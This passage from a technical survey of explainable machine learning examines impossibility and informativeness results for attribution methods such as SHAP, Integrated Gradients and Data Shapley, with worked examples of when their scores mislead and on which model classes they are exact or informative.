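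*InstaSHAP* also says that one can easily answer all the tests that Bilodeau and colleagues use from these traces, but its guarantee is essentially limited to additive classes. Interactions can reverse the direction of a trace. Consider the model $x_1(4x_2 - 3)$, where the features are independent and have mean zero. When $x_2 = 1$, the output is $x_1$, so it rises with $x_1$. The SHAP score of $x_1$ is the average of two changes in the output, which are $x_1$ with $x_2$ at its actual value and $-3x_1$ with $x_2$ averaged out. The score is therefore $-x_1$, so its trace falls as the model's output rises.

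Adding the two features' scores at every point would fix this, because completeness makes the sum equal to the prediction minus a constant. But the user would then have reconstructed predictions they could have gotten directly from the model.

The reply correctly describes what SHAP measures, so the theorem counts less against SHAP as an account of how a prediction differs from the average than against the common practice of reading its scores as advice about what to change. For example, a positive score for income looks like a reason to earn more, but neither completeness nor linearity supports that reading.

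### Do worst cases matter for trained networks?

A more serious objection is that the theorem concerns the worst model in a class, whereas a user has one trained network. The model $g$ was not produced by training, and if trained networks rarely bend just before the input, a user could do much better than guessing most of the time, even though the theorem would still hold.

The baseline affects how rare such failures are. One example is the family of functions $ax + bx^2$, explained at $x = 1$, with $a$ and $b$ drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero. The slope at the input is $a + 2b$. With the baseline at 0, the score is $a + b$, which has the opposite sign from the slope about 10% of the time. With the baseline at 0.9, the signs differ less than 1% of the time. The error rate depends on how much the functions can bend between the baseline and the input, and we can't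 infer the rate for neural networks from a toy family like this one.

Bilodeau and colleagues repeatedly trained a neural network to high accuracy on real data and computed SHAP and IG scores for various features. They then compared the answers inferred from the scores with what the networks actually did. In this experiment, specificity and sensitivity are observed frequencies, not worst cases.

For tabular data, they highlight the recourse task on Wine Quality, a dataset that relates wines' ratings to their chemical measurements. The task is to determine whether the predicted rating rises or falls when one measurement increases. SHAP and IG did little better than random guessing, with results near the line where specificity and sensitivity add up to 1.

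For images, the paper highlights the spurious-feature task on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The task is to tell whether the output is flat or varies as a feature changes, and the results were again close to guessing. This finding is weaker evidence about watermarks than it might seem, because the theorem's task changes one feature at a time and a watermark covers many pixels. A network's output can stay almost flat when any one pixel changes and still vary strongly when all of them change together.

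They also report accuracy, which can be misleading when one answer is more common than the other. If the output is flat for 80% of the features, a user who always answers "flat" is right 80% of the time without looking at any scores. After adjusting for this imbalance, the tests were no more accurate than guessing either.

These results considerably weaken the objection. The networks were trained in the ordinary way on real data, not built to make SHAP fail, and the scores still did not show whether the output was increasing or decreasing.

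The theorem covers every way of using the scores, but the experiments cover only the tests that the researchers tried. A test that compares the raw score with a threshold could fail even on a linear model. If a feature has weight $w$ and average value $\bar{x}$, its SHAP score is $w(x - \bar{x})$. When $w$ is positive, the score is positive for wines above the average and negative for wines below it, so no single threshold on the raw score gives the right direction for both. Dividing the score by $x - \bar{x}$ recovers $w$ exactly. Poor results from a threshold test can therefore reflect how the test uses the scores as well as the shape of the network.

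*$\phi$-Table* (2025) uses artificial data from a known function to separate some of these possibilities. The output depends linearly on two features, symmetrically on a third, and on another pair through an interaction. The data also include a correlated proxy, a redundant mixture of features and pure noise. The researchers ranked the features by their average absolute SHAP score, then fitted a linear approximation to find each top feature's direction. Over 100 repetitions, the approximation always recovered the right sign for the two linear features, but many of the other highly ranked features had no clear direction.

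For example, if the output depends on $x^2$ and $x is negative as often as it is positive, the feature can matter a great deal. But raising it increases the output for half the population and lowers it for the other half. A large SHAP score correctly marks the feature as important, even though its effect has no single direction across the population. This result concerns whole populations rather than individual inputs, but it suggests that the failures come mainly from features with nonlinear effects or interactions.

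How often a user will be misled thus depends on the network, the feature and the distance to the baseline. Given these experiments, anyone who infers the direction of a feature's effect from a SHAP or IG score needs evidence that this particular network is close to linear between the baseline and the input. It may be easier to change the feature slightly and run the model again.

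## Other impossibility results and the classes of models they need

The random-guessing theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues relies on two models that have the same attribution scores but behave differently. Other impossibility theorems need only one problematic model, or two models that differ only in the random seed used to train them. Narrowing the model class avoids some of these results, but others hold even for linear functions.

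### Constant scores within a linear region

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant within each linear region. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) uses this to define a requirement called weak dependence. Within a region, the scores may depend on the weights and constant term of the linear function there, but not on the input.

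They prove that no method for piecewise linear models can, in general, satisfy both weak dependence and completeness. Their version of completeness is looser than the usual one, which requires the scores to sum to the change in output. It requires only that some formula recover that change from the input, the baseline and the scores at both points. Under the usual version, the conflict appears even for $f(x) = x$ with baseline 0, because the score must equal $x$, while weak dependence requires it to stay constant.

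The proof is by counting. A linear function of $n$ features has $n$ weights and a constant term, but a method returns only $n$ scores. Two different linear functions must therefore receive the same scores, and no formula can recover the outputs of both from those scores throughout the region. (This assumes that the scores vary continuously with the weights, since a discontinuous rule could encode $n+1$ numbers in $n$.) For example, $\max(0, x-1)$ and $\max(0, x-2)$ both have slope 0 at the baseline 0 and slope 1 at the input 3, but between those points the first rises by 2 and the second by 1.

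The conflict disappears on classes where the constant term doesn't matter. For a linear model, the constant term cancels when we subtract the baseline output, so the weights are enough. A ReLU network without bias terms satisfies $f(x) = \sum_i x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$, so the gradient is enough.

Additive models do not escape. Consider

$$f(x_1,x_2) = x_1 + 2\max(0,x_1-1) + 3x_2 - 2\max(0,x_2-1).$$

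Where both features exceed 1, the slopes are 3 and 1, so the output is more sensitive to $x_1$. With a zero baseline, IG gives $(2.5, 3.5)$ at $(1.5,1.5)$, $(4,4)$ at $(2,2)$ and $(10,6)$ at $(4,4)$. The feature with the higher score changes from $x_2$ to $x_1$, although all three inputs lie in the same region. Srinivas and Fleuret get the same scores from a discontinuous function and call them counter-intuitive. Because the version here is additive, interactions cannot explain the scores, and the Shapley value gives identical ones. As before, the scores describe the change from the baseline, not the slope at the input.

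Srinivas and Fleuret avoid the conflict with their full-gradient method, which scores every bias in the network as well as the inputs. For ReLU networks, the input and bias terms add up exactly to the output. For $1-\max(0,1-x)$ at $x=2$, the function on which the plain gradient violates completeness, the input gets 0 and the outer constant gets 1. These scores are exact, but they don't help a user who wants to know what $x$ contributed. To display the result for an image, Srinivas and Fleuret merge the bias scores into one score per pixel, and they acknowledge that the theorem then applies again.

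### Advice that changes smoothly

If people use scores as advice, similar people should presumably get similar advice. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that this can be impossible. They call a method recourse sensitive if, whenever a change within a distance $\delta$ would satisfy the user, its scores, whatever their size, point in the direction of such a change. They also require the scores to change continuously with the input.

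For almost any goal defined by the outputs before and after the change, there is a continuous model for which no method meets both demands. This holds even if the method has complete knowledge of the model, so the problem isn't that the method can't tell two models apart.

Take $f(x) = x^2$, and suppose the user wants to raise the output by at least 0.5 and can move $x$ by at most 1. Moving left works exactly when $x \le 0.25$, and moving right works exactly when $x \ge -0.25$. The score must therefore be negative below $-0.25$ and positive above $0.25$. If it is continuous, it must be zero somewhere in between, where it gives no direction even though at least one works. The gradient, $2x$, is zero at $x=0$, where moving either way would work.

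Fokkema and colleagues characterize which functions have this problem when the user may change only one feature. With $n$ features there are $2n$ possible moves, one up and one down for each feature. A continuous, recourse-sensitive method exists exactly when we can assign each input that has a successful move to one such move, so that no move's group of inputs contains a limit point of another's. Inputs where the user is already satisfied may go into a "no change" group, but the other groups may not contain any of its limit points. For $x^2$ with the goal above, every input needs a move, and however we divide the inputs between left and right, one group contains a limit point of the other.

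The same function can avoid the impossibility if the goal changes. If the user needs a rise of 2, moving left works only from $x \le -0.5$ and moving right only from $x \ge 0.5$. No move succeeds in between, so the score can pass through zero there, and the gradient meets both demands. Whether the impossibility applies therefore depends on the function's shape, what the user wants and how far they can move.

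Fokkema and colleagues show that when users can change several features at once, pointing to the nearest accepted input satisfies both demands if the model is continuous and the accepted inputs form a convex set. Linear classifiers meet this sufficient condition. A classifier that accepts only points outside a circle does not, and at the centre any direction conflicts with the advice given to some nearby point.

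Fokkema and colleagues illustrate the problem with a program that accepts a profile photo if the squared difference in average brightness between person and background is large enough. If the two are equally bright, the gradient is zero for every pixel, and so is IG with a black baseline, even though making the background darker or lighter would get the photo accepted. They expect similar trouble with most non-trivial models, including decision trees and neural networks. They would put recourse before continuity, and suggest returning a set of workable directions, because the set can change continuously even when a single choice of direction can't.

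### Features a decision does not need

Classifiers with only true-or-false inputs allow a different, logic-based test of SHAP. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) call a set of features sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the prediction. A feature is relevant if it belongs to some sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed. They expect a feature to score zero exactly when it is irrelevant.

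This is stricter than dummy, which covers only features that the model never uses. Their example is a model that outputs $x_2$ when $x_1=1$ and $x_3$ when $x_1=0$:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At $(1,0,1)$ the output is 0. Fixing $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0$ guarantees this, and no other minimal set does, so $x_3$ is irrelevant.

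We compute the SHAP score of $x_3$ by treating all eight rows as equally likely. The average output is $\tfrac12$ overall and $\tfrac34$ in the rows with $x_3=1$, so fixing $x_3$ first adds $\tfrac14$. Fixing it after $x_2$ alone raises the average from $\tfrac14$ to $\tfrac12$. Once $x_1$ is fixed, fixing $x_3$ doesn't change the average. Since $x_3$ comes first in a third of the orders and second, after $x_2$, in a sixth, its score is $\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac14 + \tfrac16\cdot\tfrac14 = \tfrac18$.

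The opposite error occurs at $(1,1,1)$. Here $x_1$ is relevant, because $x_1$ and $x_2$ together guarantee the output 1. But its score is zero, because fixing $x_1$ adds $\tfrac14$ to the expected output when only $x_2$ is already fixed, subtracts $\tfrac14$ when only $x_3$ is, and changes nothing otherwise.

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four such features. For at least one input, an irrelevant feature gets a non-zero score in 99.67% of the functions, a larger absolute score than a relevant feature in 61.72%, and the largest of all in 1.9%. When they count individual inputs instead, the rates are lower, at about 75%, 10% and 0.16%. These figures weight all functions equally, so they don't show how often trained classifiers have the problem.

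Some of these cases are not clearly errors. Suppose a lender approves only applicants with both good income and good credit history. For an applicant with good history but low income, history is irrelevant because the low income guarantees refusal. If all four combinations are equally likely, SHAP gives income $-\tfrac38$ and history $+\tfrac18$. That seems a reasonable description of an applicant whose history counted in their favour but wasn't enough. The zero score for $x_1$ above is harder to defend if users read zero as "no effect".

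Because one could also object that these examples treat class labels as numbers, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) turn to regression in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*. In one version of their example, the output is 1 whenever $x_1=1$. When $x_1=0$, it is $-0.5$ if $x_2=0$ and $1.5$ if $x_2=1$. At $(1,1)$, the value of $x_1$ alone guarantees the output, yet $x_1$ scores 0 and $x_2$ scores 0.25. The average output is 0.75 with nothing fixed, 1 with $x_1$ fixed, 1.25 with $x_2$ fixed and 1 with both fixed. The score of $x_1$ is 0 because fixing it adds 0.25 if it comes first and subtracts 0.25 if it comes second, and SHAP averages the two.

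They extend the result to Lipschitz models and to models with any chosen number of derivatives. A polynomial makes the point more simply. Let both features vary uniformly and independently between 0 and 2, and take

$$f = 1 + \tfrac34(x_1-1)^2\bigl(1-6(x_2-1)^2\bigr)$$

at the input $(1,1)$. The four averages are the same as before, so the scores are too. Smoothness doesn't help because the scores depend only on these averages, which a smooth function can match.

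If a model is additive and its features are independent, SHAP gives every irrelevant feature a score of zero, because a feature that doesn't change the output when it varies alone has no effect anywhere. (This assumes that any change in output makes a feature relevant. With a tolerance, features with small effects can be irrelevant too.) But a relevant feature can still score zero. For $f(x)=x$, completeness forces a score of zero when $x$ equals its average, although $x$ alone determines the output.

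### Changing the game instead of the class

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, keep the Shapley formula but apply it to a different game. A set of features is worth 1 if fixing their values guarantees the prediction, up to a chosen tolerance for regression, and 0 otherwise. They prove that a feature then scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. The result holds without any restriction on the form of the model.

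In the regression example, the new scores are 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. In the truth table, the input $(1,0,1)$ gets the scores $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0)$. At $(1,1,1)$, a set is sufficient if it contains $x_2$ and at least one of the others. This is the lender's rule from earlier with $x_2$ in place of income, so $x_2$ gets $\tfrac23$ and the others get $\tfrac16$ each.

*The Explanation Game* (2025) adopts this game and attributes SHAP's flaws solely to the old one. The change has drawbacks, however. The new scores are never negative and sum to 1 instead of to the change in output, so the refused applicant's good history now gets a score of zero. They also don't measure how far the output would move. Shapley's axioms still hold for the game, but completeness and linearity no longer hold for models.

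Létoffé and colleagues also show that computing the new scores is NP-hard, even for a family of Boolean circuits whose ordinary SHAP scores can be computed in polynomial time. They try another fix that needs less computation, which replaces the model's output with 1 if it matches the prediction and 0 otherwise, then runs SHAP as usual. On six small decision trees, standard SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 43 of 112 cases, and the fix removed all 43. For a classifier that outputs only 0 or 1, however, the fix changes at most the signs of the scores, so the truth-table failures remain.

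### Rankings that survive retraining

The results so far concern a fixed model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, ask what happens when someone retrains the model with a new random seed. They rank features by overall importance, such as the average absolute SHAP score across many inputs, and want the ranking to be:

- faithful, placing one feature above another whenever the model gives it a higher importance
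- stable, staying the same for every retrained model
- decisive, placing one feature above the other in every pair.

They call the last property completeness, but it does not refer to scores adding up to a change in output. Their "proportionality" assumes that a feature's importance is proportional to how much the model uses it, measured, for example, by the number of splits on that feature in a set of decision trees. This also differs from the axiom that singles out IG.

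Their proof takes four lines:

1. Retraining can produce a model $f$ that gives $j$ more importance than $k$, and a model $f'$ that does the reverse.
2. A decisive ranking places one of them higher, say $j$.
3. If the ranking is stable, $j$ is also above $k$ for $f'$.
4. If it is faithful, $k$ is above $j$ for $f'$, which is a contradiction.

The first line is an assumption called the Rashomon property. It is plausible when features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated, because a model can rely on either one with little loss of accuracy. The observed flip rate on a breast cancer dataset was 48%, close to a coin toss. The proof doesn't depend on how a method computes importance, so switching from SHAP to another method helps only if the new method prevents these flips.

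How strongly a model favours one of two correlated features depends on how it learns. The table gives the ratio of the two features' importances, where $\rho$ is their correlation and $T$ is the number of trees.

| Method | Ratio | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting | $1/(1-\rho^2)$ | Each tree corrects the errors of earlier ones, so the first feature chosen takes most of the shared signal |
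| Lasso | Infinite | It keeps one feature and gives the other a weight of zero |
| Random forest | $1 + O(1/\sqrt{T})$ | The trees train independently, so their choices average out |

These ratios rest on further assumptions, and the impossibility theorem doesn't need them. Caraker and colleagues verified the theorem in the proof assistant Lean, but the boosting formula takes an idealized pattern of splits as an axiom. At $\rho=0.9$ the formula predicts a ratio of 5.3, whereas they measured 2.0 for trees with a single split and 1.3 for trees of depth 3. The infinite ratio for Lasso, a form of linear regression that penalizes large weights, applies to near-duplicate features. With moderate correlation and a small penalty, Lasso can keep both. For random forests, the ratio approaches 1 as the forest grows, but reversals remain possible because even a tiny difference in importance counts under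 the theorem.

In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable attributions. The survey had only 32% power at its 10% threshold for instability, so Caraker and colleagues consider the figure a lower bound.

They solve this by giving up decisiveness. They average the importances over many retrained models and report a tie when two features are too close to separate. They report that fewer than 1% of rankings flip with at least 25 models. The number of models needed is about $2.71\,\sigma^2/\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is the average gap between two features and $\sigma$ is how much that gap varies between models. If $\sigma$ is twice $\Delta$, 11 models are enough. The number grows without limit as the gap approaches zero, so equally important features have to be reported as tied.

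The average shows what this kind of training tends to produce, but it may not be faithful to the one model used to reject a particular applicant.

### Which conflicts a narrower class removes

| Demands in conflict | Class that removes the conflict | Simple case where it remains |
|---|---|---|
| Weak dependence and a recoverable change in output | Linear models, ReLU networks without bias terms | $\max(0,x-1)$ and $\max(0,x-2)$ |
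| Recourse and continuity | Continuous classifiers with a convex accepted set | $x^2$ |
| SHAP scores and zero for irrelevant features | Additive models with independent features | "$x_1$ and $x_2$" |
| SHAP scores and non-zero for relevant features | None that includes $f(x)=x$ | $f(x)=x$ at its average |
| Weak dependence and the usual completeness | None that includes $f(x)=x$ | $f(x)=x$ |
| Faithful, stable and decisive rankings | None in which training can return either $x_1$ or $x_2$ | $x_1$ and $x_2$ |

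The results in the first three rows depend on kinks, curvature or interactions, which a user might be able to rule out. The random-guessing theorem belongs in this group because it doesn't apply to linear models. In the last three rows, linear functions are enough to cause the conflict. Any class that excludes them would be too small to be useful, so the requirements have to change instead.

For rankings, the relevant class is the set of models that training can return, which may be much smaller than the set the architecture can represent. Ridge regression, for example, has a single solution for a given dataset and penalty, so a new random seed cannot reverse its ranking of features, but a new sample of data can. Caraker and colleagues also list zero correlation between features as a way to avoid the impossibility, but that isn't enough if two features have equal effects, because sampling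 noise can still put either one first.

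## Function classes on which attributions are exact or informative

Narrowing the model class can remove a contradiction without making the scores useful. On some classes, however, a method is exact, meaning that its scores recover the parts that make up the model. On some, its scores are informative, meaning that a user can infer something from them about the model's output on other inputs. Exact scores are not always informative. For example, SHAP is exact on every additive model, but a user who has its scores can still be unable to rule out any behaviour on other inputs.

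### Additive models and limited interactions

For an additive model $g_1(x_1) + \dots + g_n(x_n)$, the SHAP score of feature $i$ is $g_i(x_i)$ minus the average of $g_i$ over the data. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) proves that this formula holds with marginal averaging, however strongly the features depend on each other. With conditional averaging, the formula requires independent features, which is why the ignored district got credit in the earlier job example.

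They also checked the result with standard software. They trained an additive model on US census data about travel to work and computed KernelSHAP scores for one feature. The scores lay almost exactly on that feature's curve in the model.

A similar result covers models with interactions, and it uses the weights $c_T$ from Shapley's proof. For a single input, the weight of a set $T$ is a number. As the input varies, the weight becomes a function $f_T$ of the features in $T$, and the model is the sum of these functions:

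$$f(x) = \sum_{T} f_T(x_T), \qquad f_T(x_T) = \sum_{S \subseteq T} (-1)^{|T|-|S|}\, v(S).$$

SHAP divides each $f_T$ equally among the features in $T$, which loses information. Suppose two features are independent with mean zero, and compare the models $x_1 + x_1x_2$ and $2.5x_1 + x_2$ at the input $(2,3)$. Both predict 8, and SHAP assigns the scores $(5,3)$ to both. But if $x_2$ changes to $-3$, the first model predicts $-4$ and the second predicts 2.

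Bordt and von Luxburg's *n*-Shapley Values avoid this by also scoring groups of features, up to a maximum size the user chooses. If no interaction in the model involves more features than this maximum, each group's score is exactly its $f_T$. With groups of up to two features, the first model above gets 2 for $x_1$, 0 for $x_2$ and 6 for the pair, while the second gets 5, 3 and 0.

Scoring groups of features makes the explanation longer. Ten features have 55 scores with groups of up to two, and 1,023 with groups of every size. Interactions among many features are also hard to estimate. In tests on artificial checkerboard functions, Bordt and von Luxburg could measure a three-way interaction precisely. They could detect a seven-way interaction, but measuring it precisely would have taken far too many samples. Small samples also produced spurious lower-order effects.

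Even an exact decomposition depends on the reference distribution. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent with mean 1, the product $x_1x_2$ splits into $1 + (x_1-1) + (x_2-1) + (x_1-1)(x_2-1)$, so each feature has an effect of its own. If their means are zero, the same product is a pure interaction.

Attributions for nearly linear models are close to those for linear models. Taimeskhanov and Garreau consider methods that satisfy completeness, dummy and linearity, and whose scores change by at most $L$ times the largest change in the model's output. For inputs between 0 and 1, they prove that the scores differ from the gradient times $x - x'$ by at most $LnM/2$, where $n$ is the number of features and $M$ is the maximum rate at which the gradient changes. For Baseline Shapley, $L$ is at most $2\sqrt{n}$, so the bound is $n^{1.5}M$, or about $32M$ for ten features and $1{,}000M$ for a hundred.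 With many features, this bound is useful only if $M$ is very small. IG doesn't meet the condition on $L$, but because it averages gradients along a line, its scores differ from the gradient times $x - x'$ by at most $\sqrt{n}\,M$.

### Scoring training data

The Shapley formula can also score training data. In Data Shapley, the players are training examples or data sources, and $v(S)$ is usually the validation accuracy of a model trained on $S$. People often select data by keeping the $k$ highest-scoring examples. The results range from much better than random selection to no better.

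Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, explain the inconsistency with the same kind of argument as the random-guessing theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues. If $v$ can be any function, no test based on the scores can guarantee more than guessing when it compares the value of two subsets. (Comparing the full dataset with no data at all is an exception, because efficiency settles it.)

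Their example has three clients who supply data, and validation data drawn equally from three sources, A, B and C. In the first case, each client holds data from a different source, so any two clients together reach an accuracy of $\tfrac23$. In the second, client 1 has data from A and B, client 2 has the same data, and client 3 has data from C. Clients 1 and 2 together again reach $\tfrac23$, but client 3 with either of them reaches 1. Every client scores $\tfrac13$ in both cases, so one can't tell from the scores that clients 1 and 2 are duplicates in the second.

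Data Shapley selects optimally if $v$ has the form

$$v(S) = h\Bigl(w_0 + \sum_{i \in S} w_i\Bigr)$$

for some non-decreasing function $h$. Wang and colleagues call this a monotonically transformed modular function. Each example has a fixed weight, and only the total matters. If $w_i \ge w_j$, replacing example $j$ with example $i$ never lowers $v$, so $i$ scores at least as high as $j$. The highest scores therefore pick out the largest weights, apart from ties that make no difference. The scores need only put the examples in the right order, which is less than exactness requires.

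Wang and colleagues show that $v$ has this form for some kernel methods, which classify an input by a weighted vote of the training examples, when $v$ records whether the model classifies one validation example correctly. Accuracy over many validation examples averages functions with different weights, and the average can lack this form. In the duplicate clients example, accuracy on each source alone has the form, since it depends only on whether someone in $S$ holds that source's data. Overall accuracy does not, because client 1 alone beats client 3 alone, which requires $w_1 > w_3$, while client 2 does better with client 3 than with client 1, which requires $w_3 > w_1$.

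Another favourable case is a dataset with $k$ clean examples and some bad ones, where swapping a bad example for a clean one never lowers accuracy. Selecting the $k$ highest scores is then optimal, though the guarantee covers only that value of $k$. In experiments with logistic regression, Wang and colleagues flipped the labels of some examples. Without flipped labels, Data Shapley did about as well as random selection and much worse than the best of 50,000 random subsets. With many flipped labels, it came close to that best subset or beat it. (They measured accuracy on the same validation data that they used to compute the scores.)

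Wang and colleagues also give users a way to check whether their own case is favourable. The user fits a function of the form above to accuracies already computed for Data Shapley and measures how much of the variation it fails to explain. Across 200 noisy versions of each dataset, better fits were associated with better data selection. When the fit was poor, the results varied widely, as expected, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. They are less confident about using the check to compare datasets from different domains.

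*Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) reports a more gradual guarantee, due to Chi and colleagues, for cases where additional data never hurt and have diminishing returns. If every example always adds at least a fraction $1-c$ of what it would add alone, the selected subset is worth at least $(1-c)^2$ times as much as the best subset of the same size. One factor appears because an example's score can be as low as $1-c$ times its value alone, and the other because the selected examples can overlap. With $c = 0.2$, the guarantee is 64%. The duplicate clients have $c = 1$, because each adds nothing once the other is present, so their guarantee is zero.

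### What an explanation rules out

A user who knows that a score is exact may still not know what it implies about other inputs. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, propose a test for this. The user knows that the model $f$ belongs to a class $\mathcal{F}$, sees the prediction at $x_0$, and then receives an explanation $E(f,x_0)$. Each step shrinks the set of possible models:

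$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F} : g(x_0) = f(x_0)\}, \qquad \mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} : E(g,x_0) = E(f,x_0)\}.$$

We draw $m$ test inputs at random from the data distribution. The explanation is informative for samples of size $m$ if, with positive probability, some model in $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$ produces a list of outputs on them that no model in $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ can produce.

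An attribution can rule out a few models without being informative. The gradient of a decision tree is zero wherever it exists, so a gradient of zero at $x_0$ excludes only trees that split exactly there. Moving the split slightly in any excluded tree gives a tree that is not excluded and has the same outputs on the test inputs.

This definition comes from the revision of 30 November 2026, titled *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*. The 2025 versions compared the two sets by their Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a set can match random labels of $+1$ and $-1$. An explanation was informative if it lowered the complexity. But if outputs are unbounded, both complexities can be infinite, so neither is lower. The old measure could also miss information. Among all functions with values between $-1$ and $1$, learning that all other outputs are exactly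 $1$ or $-1$ rules out every intermediate value there but leaves the complexity at its maximum. Any explanation that lowers the complexity is still informative under the new definition, so the change only adds cases.

Günther and colleagues apply the test to four kinds of explanation: gradients, SHAP with marginal averaging, counterfactuals and anchors. An anchor is a rule such as "income below 30,000 and age under 25", together with its precision, which is the share of rule-satisfying cases that get the same decision as $x_0$.

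| Explanation | Uninformative on | Informative on |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Differentiable functions, even with bounded slopes; all polynomials; linear functions with tiny ripples | Linear functions; functions whose slopes are bounded and change at a bounded rate; polynomials with bounded degree and coefficients |
| SHAP | Trees of any depth; additive models built from such trees | Trees of limited depth; functions that are constant on each cell of a known grid |
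| Anchor with precision below 1 | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision 1 | – | Trees of any depth |
| Some counterfactual | Trees of any depth; continuous functions; differentiable functions | Trees of limited depth; functions with a known Lipschitz constant |
| Nearest counterfactual | – | Trees of any depth; continuous functions; differentiable functions |

The nearest counterfactual is informative on such large classes because every closer input must get the same decision as $x_0$. Search algorithms usually return a nearby counterfactual without proving that it is the nearest, so they don't provide this guarantee. Searching along one feature at a time doesn't help either, because random test inputs almost never lie on the lines searched.

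### Linear functions with ripples

If the user knows that a model is linear, the prediction and gradient at one point determine the model. But if the user knows only that the model is differentiable and stays within $\varepsilon$ of some linear function, the gradient gives no information about the outputs on test inputs, however small $\varepsilon$ is.

The function $x - 0.002\sin(1000x)$ never differs from $x$ by more than 0.002, but its slope at 0 is $-1$ rather than 1. By reshaping a ripple like this sine term very close to an input, we can give the model almost any gradient there without changing its output on a finite set of test inputs. So if a user assumes exact linearity, a ripple too small to see in the outputs can invalidate their confident conclusions.

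A limit on curvature restores the connection between a function's values and its slope. If a function of one feature stays within 0.01 of a line and its slope changes by at most 2 per unit, then its slope at any point at least 0.1 from the ends of the range is within 0.2 of the line's slope. With a larger difference in slope, the function would have to move more than 0.01 from the line or bend more sharply than the limit allows.

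SHAP handles ripples better because it averages outputs, so changing every output by at most $\varepsilon$ changes each score by at most $2\varepsilon$. IG doesn't share this advantage. Consider

$$f(x_1,x_2) = x_1 + x_2 + 0.001\sin\bigl(5000(x_1-x_2)\bigr)$$

at $(1,1)$ with a zero baseline. The ripple is zero everywhere on the straight line from baseline to input, but its slopes there are 5 and $-5$. IG therefore gives $(6,-4)$, while Baseline Shapley stays within 0.001 of $(1,1)$. Both pairs sum to 2, so completeness doesn't reveal the problem. On this class SHAP is far more useful than the gradient, the reverse of the earlier comparison on smooth functions, where the gradient did better.

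### Exact but uninformative

SHAP can be uninformative even on additive models, where it is exact. Günther and colleagues prove this for additive models whose components are trees of any depth, and the 2026 revision of their paper keeps the result.

A one-feature example shows why. Suppose $x$ is uniform between 0 and 1, the model outputs only 0 or 1, and at $x = 0.2$ the output is 1 and the SHAP score is 0.5. The average output must then be 0.5. If the user knows that the model is a tree with a single split, they can recover the whole function, which is 1 below 0.5 and 0 above it.

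If the tree can have any depth, the output at 0.3 could still be 0 or 1. We can make it 0 by setting the output to 0 on an interval of width 0.001 around 0.3 and moving the main split from 0.5 to 0.501. The average is still 0.5, so the score at 0.2 doesn't change. The same construction works for any finite list of test inputs. The score remains exact, since the model's output at 0.2 is 0.5 above its average, but we can't tell from it where else the output is high or low.

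With more features, the proof reshapes only one component in this way, so a single continuous feature is enough. For trees with interactions, the proof uses the fact that SHAP scores depend only on the average output and on outputs at points that share at least one feature value with $x_0$. If all the features are continuous, random test inputs almost never share a value with $x_0$. In a loan dataset with columns such as employment type, they often do, so this proof no longer applies.

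The positive results for SHAP are weaker than they look, because the proofs for shallow trees and for grids use only the sum of the scores, which by completeness reveals the average output. The proofs would work equally well if the user received that average and no scores. They therefore don't establish that dividing credit among features adds anything, although for linear models it clearly does, because each score reveals the feature's weight whenever the feature differs from its average.

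Günther and colleagues give another example in which the division adds no information. Two features are always equal in the data, the model is constant on each cell of a grid, and the user already knows that its average output is zero. Marginal averaging evaluates the model on combinations where the features differ, which never occur. We can therefore choose the outputs on real cases freely and set the outputs on the other combinations to produce the required scores.

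The required sample can also be very large. For a grid with $k$ cells along each of $n$ features, the proof requires $k^n - 1$ test inputs, which is almost ten billion for ten features with ten cells each.

### How strict is the test?

An explanation that counts as uninformative can still help a user predict a model's outputs. The test draws the inputs first and then checks whether some model in the class could produce a given list of outputs on them. A user instead has one fixed model and sees new inputs afterwards. If an anchor has a precision of 0.95, a new case that satisfies the rule gets the same decision with probability 0.95, whatever the class. The anchor still counts as uninformative on trees of any depth, because the 5% of exceptions could include every test input in the sample. Similarly, in the one-feature example, the user learns that half of all future cases get an output of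 1.

The negative results therefore matter most to an auditor who needs guarantees about particular cases or doubts the model developer's honesty, and less to someone who wants to be right on average.

More explanations of the same kind don't usually help such an auditor. Günther and colleagues extend the negative results in the table's first two rows, and those for arbitrary counterfactuals, to any finite number of explained inputs. If the model can be any differentiable function, an auditor with a thousand gradients still learns nothing about other inputs. Anchors are a partial exception, since two imperfect anchors that overlap can together amount to a perfect one.

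Information about the model near the input does help. Günther and colleagues propose reporting a gradient together with a radius $r$ and a number $\delta$, with a guarantee that within distance $r$ the gradient changes by at most $\delta$ times the distance moved. Suppose a model of one feature has slope 2 at the input, with $r = 0.5$ and $\delta = 1$. Raising the feature by 0.5 must then raise the output by between 0.875 and 1.125. Together, the gradient, $r$ and $\delta$ are informative even on the class of continuously differentiable functions with bounded slopes, where the gradient alone is not. But the explanation is only as trustworthy as the work done to establish the guarantee for the trained network.

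### Building scores from simple functions

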